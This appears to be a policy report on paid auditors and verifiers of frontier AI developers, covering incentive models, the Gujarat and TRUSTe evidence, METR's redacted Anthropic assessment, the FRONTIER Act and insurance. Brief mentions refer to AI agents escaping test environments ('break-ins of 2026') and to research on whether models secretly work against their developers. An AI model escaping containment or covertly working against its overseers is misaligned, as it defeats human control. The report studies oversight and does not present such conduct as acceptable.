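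## Audits and certificates when the audited company pays

A limit on risk works only if someone checks that companies stay within it. Governments and customers often leave this to auditors, whom the audited company usually chooses and pays. The signatories of the Accord have promised to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026. An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to overlook its failings. Good evidence from other industries shows how much this matters and how to correct it.

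### The steps of an audit

Suppose that a developer says its AI agents cannot leave their test environment. An audit of that claim has seven steps:

1. **Criteria.** The auditor needs something definite to compare the developer with, for example that no agent can reach the internet and that staff investigate every alarm within an hour.
2. **Scope.** The contract lists the models, teams and dates that the audit covers. If it covers only released models, the auditor will miss internal tests, where the break-ins of 2026 began.
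3. **Access.** The developer opens its logs, code and records, and lets the auditor talk to staff.
4. **Testing.** The auditor picks a sample of alarms, traces what staff did about each one, and tries to get an agent out.
5. **Opinion.** The auditor states whether the developer met the criteria, how sure it is and what it could not check.
6. **Publication.** The contract settles who reads the report and who can remove parts of it first.
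7. **Follow-up.** The developer fixes the problems and the auditor checks the repairs.

Developers keep changing their models, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

A company that pays for an audit can influence most of these steps without asking anyone to lie. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

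People often use "audit" for several different activities:

| Activity | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What a model can do or tends to do | Researchers test whether a model helps novices plan a cyberattack |
| Audit | Whether a company's conduct or claims meet set criteria | An auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests that its policy requires |
| Certification | That a company or product meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period | A certifier confirms that a developer's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
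| Accreditation | That an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body observes the certifier at work |

### When it pays to pass a bad client

Let F be the future profit that an auditor would lose by failing a client, p the probability that someone discovers a false pass, and s the penalty for it, including fines and lost business. An auditor that cares only about money is tempted to pass a bad client when

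F > ps.

Suppose that an audit firm makes a profit of $400,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. The developer will replace the firm if the audit result is a fail, so the firm would lose $2 million in future profit (F), ignoring interest. A false pass has a 5 percent chance of coming to light and would then cost the firm $20 million, so the expected penalty is $1 million. On average, the firm is therefore $1 million better off giving a false pass than failing the developer.

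A change to any of the three terms could reverse this. The expected penalty would be $3 million if the chance of discovery rose to 15 percent, or $2.5 million if the penalty rose to $50 million. If the law limited contracts to two years, F would fall to $800,000. But a large penalty may not deter a small firm, which can't lose more than it owns, and many organisations that evaluate AI are small.

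Auditors often argue that they would not risk their reputation for any single client. That is a good argument if failures come to light quickly, but a weak safeguard against a rare catastrophe may go unnoticed for years. A reputation for leniency can also attract clients.

The people who do an audit may also depend on the client more than their firm does. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. This was a small part of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was vital to the partner who ran the audit. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after Enron's accounts turned out to be false. Approving them had protected the partner's most important client, but it was a very bad risk for the firm.

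### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on changing these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

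In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system, which made four changes, and left the rest under the old one.

| Change | How it worked | Effect on the inequality |
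|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lottery, and the plant could not replace it | Lowered F, because leniency could no longer win future business from the plant |
| Central payment | A common fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported | Lowered F, because the plant no longer controlled the fee; may have raised s, because auditors had better-paid work to lose |
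| Back-checks | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings without warning, typically within two weeks | Raised p |
| Pay for accuracy, in the second year | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Raised s, because inaccuracy could now cost 17,500 rupees per audit |

The simple inequality leaves out the cost of taking a reading, which an auditor saves by inventing one. Under the old system, the fee was often too low to cover that cost, and the higher fee corrected this too.

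To measure honesty, the researchers compared auditors' readings with back-checks at plants in both groups. Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

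Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The dirtiest plants reduced their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think that the changes reinforced one another. Back-checks alone, for example, would still leave auditors competing for clients who want a lenient report. The old rules already included rotation and the threat of losing a licence, so it is doubtful that either would be enough for AI auditors.

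Applying the results to AI also requires some caution. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney a week later, but no similar measurement can check a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Back-checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a safeguard blocks the requests that the first evaluator said it blocked.

### TRUSTe and the websites that wanted a seal

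Audits were mandatory for Gujarat's plants, but a voluntary certificate can attract the worse performers, as Responsible Care did. TRUSTe, founded in 1997, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether the seals were a reliable sign of a trustworthy site. He compared a list of certified sites with results from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked websites for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems.

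SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the other popular sites in Edelman's sample. A competing seal from the Better Business Bureau had stricter entry requirements, and Edelman found that its certified sites were slightly more trustworthy than average.

The comparison does not show that certification made any website worse, and SiteAdvisor tested for some things that TRUSTe's privacy rules did not cover. But in 2014 the FTC charged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped.

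A voluntary certificate for AI developers could attract the wrong companies in the same way if it were easy to get. Requiring every frontier developer to undergo an audit would prevent this, but it would not make the auditors honest.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of frontier developers. It launched in January 2026 alongside the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, with Brundage as lead author. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and will not conduct audits itself. AVERI therefore has no audit clients to please, though its funders include an insurance company that writes AI standards. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations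 that test AI systems or products.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of a report can tell how much the auditor was able to check.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access; the auditor relies heavily on information that the company provides | Mainly how a particular AI system behaves | The best existing practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
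| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Access across the company's systems and processes, with few assumptions left unchecked | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

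The higher levels may require access to a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor could inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices, or read an AI system's summary instead of the original. The summary would have to be trustworthy, which is one reason the higher levels still need research. Kahn describes AAL-4 as "treaty grade", meaning countries could rely on it to check one another's compliance with an agreement.

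The levels describe the depth of an audit but don't specify who pays for it. An auditor with excellent access and a valuable contract can still keep quiet about what it finds. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between industry and audit jobs, and they want to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the client pay.

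### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The non-profit evaluator METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. The answer matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one, and because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for this acceleration.

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work. According to METR's description, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they had benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, records of how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some subjects. METR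 did not use the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's main benchmark index, the speedup was 1.9 times, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions.

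Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow development, among other material. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and explain where they mattered.

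Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument against telling the public everything, but a weaker one against telling a government, which could read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

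METR also reviewed a public risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. This work was closer to an audit, because METR compared a company's claim with the evidence. Anthropic said in the report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

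Anthropic and METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It is unclear whether METR's findings prompted the announcement.

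METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and imprecise staff survey (METR, 2026).

METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, so it has no fee to lose by criticising them. But Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR cannot do this kind of work without the company's permission. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might lose it access in future. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR's record of public criticism suggests that these pressures have not silenced it. Outsiders can't see whether it softened anything, which is also true of paid auditors.

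### Who controls an embedded evaluator's report

Anthropic has since agreed to give METR more freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-level access, under an arrangement separate from the November assessment. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company laptops and office space, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may question these publicly if it does not reveal the redacted material.

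Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do limited investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier. An organisation that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason not to annoy the company, even if it earns nothing from the work.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish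 what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

These terms at least let readers know when something is missing. But the company still chooses the evaluator, and it can switch to a more accommodating one when the agreement ends.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

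The Accord requires an "independent" auditor or evaluator but does not define independence. Desai objects that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties to the client, use defined criteria and undergo outside quality review. She also notes that people who understand how models behave may know little about auditing a company's controls, and vice versa.

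Desai discloses in her article that she is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Schellman also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Her central complaint is still correct, and anyone can check it against the Accord's single page of text. Her commercial interest matters more in judging the remedy, because strict accreditation requirements would favour established firms like hers and might exclude non-profits such as METR, which have more experience with frontier models. The main safeguards she lists would also make bad work easier to detect, but the client would still choose and pay its auditor.

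Under Anthropic's own definition, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. One of its evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership with Anthropic. As at Andersen, an evaluator may risk losing other business tied to the company as well as the assessment fee.

Accreditation already exists for one kind of AI certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It adds to general rules for certifiers, which forbid them to certify a management system they recently helped design. A national accreditation body checks that certifiers follow these rules and can withdraw its approval from those that don't. In the inequality, accreditation raises p and s but does not change F.

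Certifiers in turn pay the accreditation body, so the conflict of interest can reappear one level up. EU law limits this by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which must not seek a profit. A certifier therefore cannot switch to a more lenient accreditation body in its own country.

Even an approved certifier may check a company's management system without testing its products. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP hid the evidence before announced inspections. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, although it had to act on evidence that something was wrong. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is similarly limited because it covers how a company manages its AI work,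 not whether a particular model is safe.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, addresses this by requiring tests of the product. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurance company that helps fund AVERI, and covers subjects including security, safety, reliability and data protection. Desai describes a new joint offering with the American accountants' professional body that combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, a common type of report on how a technology company protects its customers' data. Testers return every quarter as risks change, so a certificate is less likely to be out of date. AIUC also loses money if an agent it has insured causes damage, which gives it a reason to be strict. But AIUC-1 is for agents that businesses use, such as customer-service software, and does not determine whether a frontier developer should train or release its next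 model.

For audits of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect and discipline accounting firms. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would make poor audits more likely to be detected and increase the penalty for them across the profession. However, companies still pay their own financial auditors after more than twenty years of such oversight.

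The Accord's signatories could copy more of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. With only six companies and few qualified evaluators, a pure lottery might assign a company an auditor that does not understand its systems or has former colleagues working there. An outside body could instead choose from a short list and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. Repeat tests would give more people access to dangerous information, so the second team might have to work on the company's premises.

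Even if auditors reported honestly, someone with the power to act on their reports would still have to read them. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. Under the Accord, an auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and no federal agency has to act on a bad result.

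## Licensed private verifiers and compulsory insurance

Several American bills would go further than the Accord by having the government license outside verifiers and read their reports. A competing proposal would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever vouches for a developer's safety also pays for part of any damage the developer causes.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It would work roughly like this:

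1. The government decides which outcomes AI companies must achieve.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
4. The regulator sets detailed rules for its clients and checks that they follow them.
5. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licences of regulators whose clients fall short.

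Suppose the government wants chatbots to refuse at least 99.9 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon. One private regulator might make its clients scan every conversation, while another might make them remove dangerous material from the training data. Either method would be acceptable if it met the target, and the regulator that met it more cheaply would win clients. Clark and Hadfield expect this competition to attract money and talent to regulation. This system differs from self-regulation because the government sets the target.

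Legal services in England and Wales already work somewhat like this. A public board oversees several bodies that regulate lawyers, and some firms can choose between them.

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026) presents the idea as a way to avoid both detailed government rules and excessive delegation to industry. In an earlier version (2023), they acknowledge that it will not work in all circumstances. They also want a formal, public procedure for "regulating the regulator", a phrase quoted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What are regulatory markets?* (2020).

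### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A private body licensed by the government would certify that participating developers met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could sue the criminal but generally not the developer.

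The government could license any number of private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball proposes that they oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover much smaller firms.

Legal protection gives developers a reason to join voluntarily. But developers that expect many lawsuits benefit most from it, so a lenient body could attract careless clients, as TRUSTe's privacy seal did. To counter this, Ball proposes that the government audit the private bodies and revoke the licences of negligent ones. A developer that had been reckless or deceitful would also lose its protection.

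### California's failed bill and Connecticut's pilot

Ball wrote his paper while a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom backed a California bill, SB 813, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Under the bill, the state attorney general would have accredited private organisations, and developers that met those organisations' standards would have gained protection from tort liability. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* describes the hoped-for result as a "race to the top" in safety standards.

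The bill failed in the 2026 session. Its main weakness was that if a certifier wrongly approved a developer's safeguards, a person harmed as a result might have had no claim against the developer and had to bear the loss.

Connecticut chose weaker protection in SB 5, a broad AI law enacted in spring 2026. The law creates a pilot lasting several years, in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), the usual American name for licensed private verifiers. An IVO's certificate will help a company defend itself in court but will not block the case entirely. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it, arguing that it would fragment regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes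 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The pilot could supply evidence that the debate lacks, particularly if the department has a second verifier repeat some of the assessments. The number of certificates issued will be little help in judging how strict a verifier is, because a strict verifier with good clients and a lenient one with bad clients would both approve most of their clients.

### Three tiers of developer in the FRONTIER Act

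The most detailed federal plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
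| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

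The auditor in the middle tier checks whether a developer kept its promises, while the independent verification organization (IVO) in the top tier judges if those promises were good enough. The IVO's review would fill the biggest gap in California's SB 53, which allows weak frameworks.

The thresholds also have gaps. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but had no revenue would stay in the bottom tier, because the upper tiers require both revenue and spending. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Ball estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400 percent a year, so a dangerous model may soon need far fewer than 10^26 operations.

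### How the verifiers would work

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system:

1. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan with its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer retains a licensed IVO and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO examines models that the developer uses internally as well as those it releases.
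3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate.
5. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the original.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

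Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time improves on METR's assessment of Anthropic, because the developer could not remove anything before the government read it.

However, the standard that IVOs apply is vague. Mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO that compared only expected values would pass a model expected to bring $200 billion of benefits despite a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, since the expected damage is $100 billion. Another IVO might reasonably fail the same model. Hadfield and Clark's scheme relies on the government to set the required outcome, but this definition leaves much of that decision to whichever verifier the developer hires.

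A bad report would not by itself stop a model either. The bill requires the developer to reply to the report's recommendations but not to carry them all out, though the department could write regulations that make some corrections compulsory. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failures such as refusing access or misleading the government.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use to address an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and violating one could bring a penalty of $10 million a day. Federal officials could use no other power to restrict a model on the basis of such a risk. The bill would therefore supply the upper levels of an enforcement pyramid and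 prevent a repeat of the improvised restrictions of summer 2026, at least where officials justified them by citing such a risk.

Supporters see the flexibility as the bill's main strength. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. But Congress could set a fixed limit on risk, or tell the Under Secretary to set one, and still let verifiers decide how to test for it.

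### Conflicts of interest and legal immunity

The bill has firmer rules on conflicts of interest for the middle tier's auditors than for IVOs. An auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. For IVOs, the bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts and on disclosure of funding. Developers choose and pay both the auditors and the IVOs.

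IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would assess a frontier model, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But this immunity also means that people harmed by a verifier's carelessness could not sue it. Congress could have kept some of the deterrent by capping an IVO's liability at a multiple of its fees.

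Developers get no such protection. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, including ordinary tort law, and regulate how people use AI, but they could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

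The bill's timing could leave a gap, because the restriction on states has no delayed start, but the largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first one capable of the work is licensed. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI, the institute that promotes outside audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

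### After the November elections

Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep stricter laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new session starts in January will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce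 theirs.

The Democratic majority makes a strict bill more likely to pass the House, but President Trump could veto it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. The legislator, Doug Fiefia, said that Utah was considering its own compulsory audits and looking for a way to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors.

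### Review by a government agency instead

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, doubts that private verifiers can do the most important tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his argument that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act.

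Under their bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before releasing it or substantially changing a released one. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to test whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

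The NSA does not depend on clients and can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about real attackers. But its review would miss much that an IVO could catch. The review would happen before release, whereas the break-ins of 2026 began in internal tests, and it would focus on how a model could help attackers rather than on how well its developer manages risk. Developers would also benefit from the deadline if the agency is short of staff. Congress could combine the two bills by having the NSA run the tests that need classified information and IVOs monitor companies continuously.

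### Would verifiers compete on leniency?

The Institute for Law & AI's main objection to IVOs is that developers would choose and pay them. New York State's vehicle inspections suggest that licensing does not solve this problem. Drivers there can have their cars' emissions tested at any of thousands of state-licensed private garages. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

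A garage can afford to lose one driver, but an IVO might have only two or three clients. Losing one by being strict could cost it a third of its income or more.

The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO's licence to be revoked if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer ignored. This exception rewards honest reporting, though it may also encourage IVOs to recommend every conceivable precaution to protect themselves. The threat of revocation is less credible if there are few IVOs. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained, which has given regulators good reason not to put another out of business.

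Supporters also want to judge verifiers by results. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said the FRONTIER Act could create competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Results are a good standard for frequent harms such as car accidents but a poor one for catastrophes. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 3 percent chance. The strict verifier has a 90 percent chance (0.99^10) of a clean record after ten years and the lenient one has a 74 percent chance (0.97^10), so their results will probably look the same.

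Government checks are more promising because they don't have to wait for a disaster. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, much like the surprise repeat measurements that helped make auditors honest in Gujarat. But the bill sets no minimum number of these checks, and the department would need staff who could tell a bad assessment from a good one. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent, but only for the market as a whole.

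Even with these safeguards, a developer can replace an IVO it finds too strict. The Under Secretary could instead assign IVOs to developers for a fixed term and let a developer dismiss one early only with permission. The rest of the licensing system would stay the same.

### Insurance as regulation

The Institute for Law & AI would rely on compulsory liability insurance. An IVO that wrongly approves a developer may lose its licence, whereas an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay claims with its own money. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) classes insurance as a form of market governance, which reduces risk by measuring and pricing it.

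An insurer can influence a client in several ways. It can charge less if the client takes precautions, or make those precautions a condition of the policy. It can inspect the client's premises, as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has done to check boilers since 1866. It can also exclude certain losses or refuse to cover the client at all. An AI insurer might, for example, require a developer to keep agents under test off the internet and send an engineer to check.

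A lower premium gives a developer a reason to pay for a safety measure if the saving exceeds the measure's cost. Let L be the loss from an accident, p₀ its annual probability without the measure and p₁ its probability with it. Let k be the premium for each dollar of expected loss, which is more than 1 because the insurer has expenses and wants a profit. If the policy covers the whole loss, the measure pays for itself when

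k(p₀ − p₁)L > c,

where c is its annual cost. Suppose that an accident would cost $200 million, and that a measure costing $1.5 million a year cuts its probability from 2 percent to 1 percent. If k is 1.25, the premium falls from $5 million to $2.5 million.

| Developer's position | What the measure saves it each year | Does the measure pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and able to pay $200 million | $2 million | Yes |
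| Uninsured, with assets of only $50 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Insured, and the premium reflects the measure | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Insured, and the premium is the same either way | Nothing | No |

Compulsory insurance can help most when a developer could not pay for the damage it might cause. But the insurer has to know which safety measures the developer has adopted and how well they work. If it charges every developer the same premium, insurance makes things worse by removing a rich developer's own reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

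### When the loss is larger than the policy

The incentive also weakens once the damage exceeds what the policy and the developer can pay. Let M be the policy's limit and A the assets that the developer would lose on top of it. If L is larger than M and A together, the measure is worth

(p₀ − p₁)(kM + A)

to the developer, but (p₀ − p₁)L to society.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the policy pays up to $1 billion and the developer has $20 billion of assets. A safety measure would cut the annual probability of the catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. The measure is worth $50 million a year to society but only about $10.6 million to the developer, including about $0.6 million from a lower premium. If the measure costs $30 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to adopt it. Raising the policy limit to $10 billion would make the measure worth only $16.25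 million to the developer. The insurer also has little reason to press for the measure, because it pays the same $1 billion whether the damage is $2 billion or $100 billion.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages that reflected the larger risk. The developer would then pay for some of the danger while it could still afford to, and its insurer would care about near misses. Some large states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change the law before insurers could price this risk.

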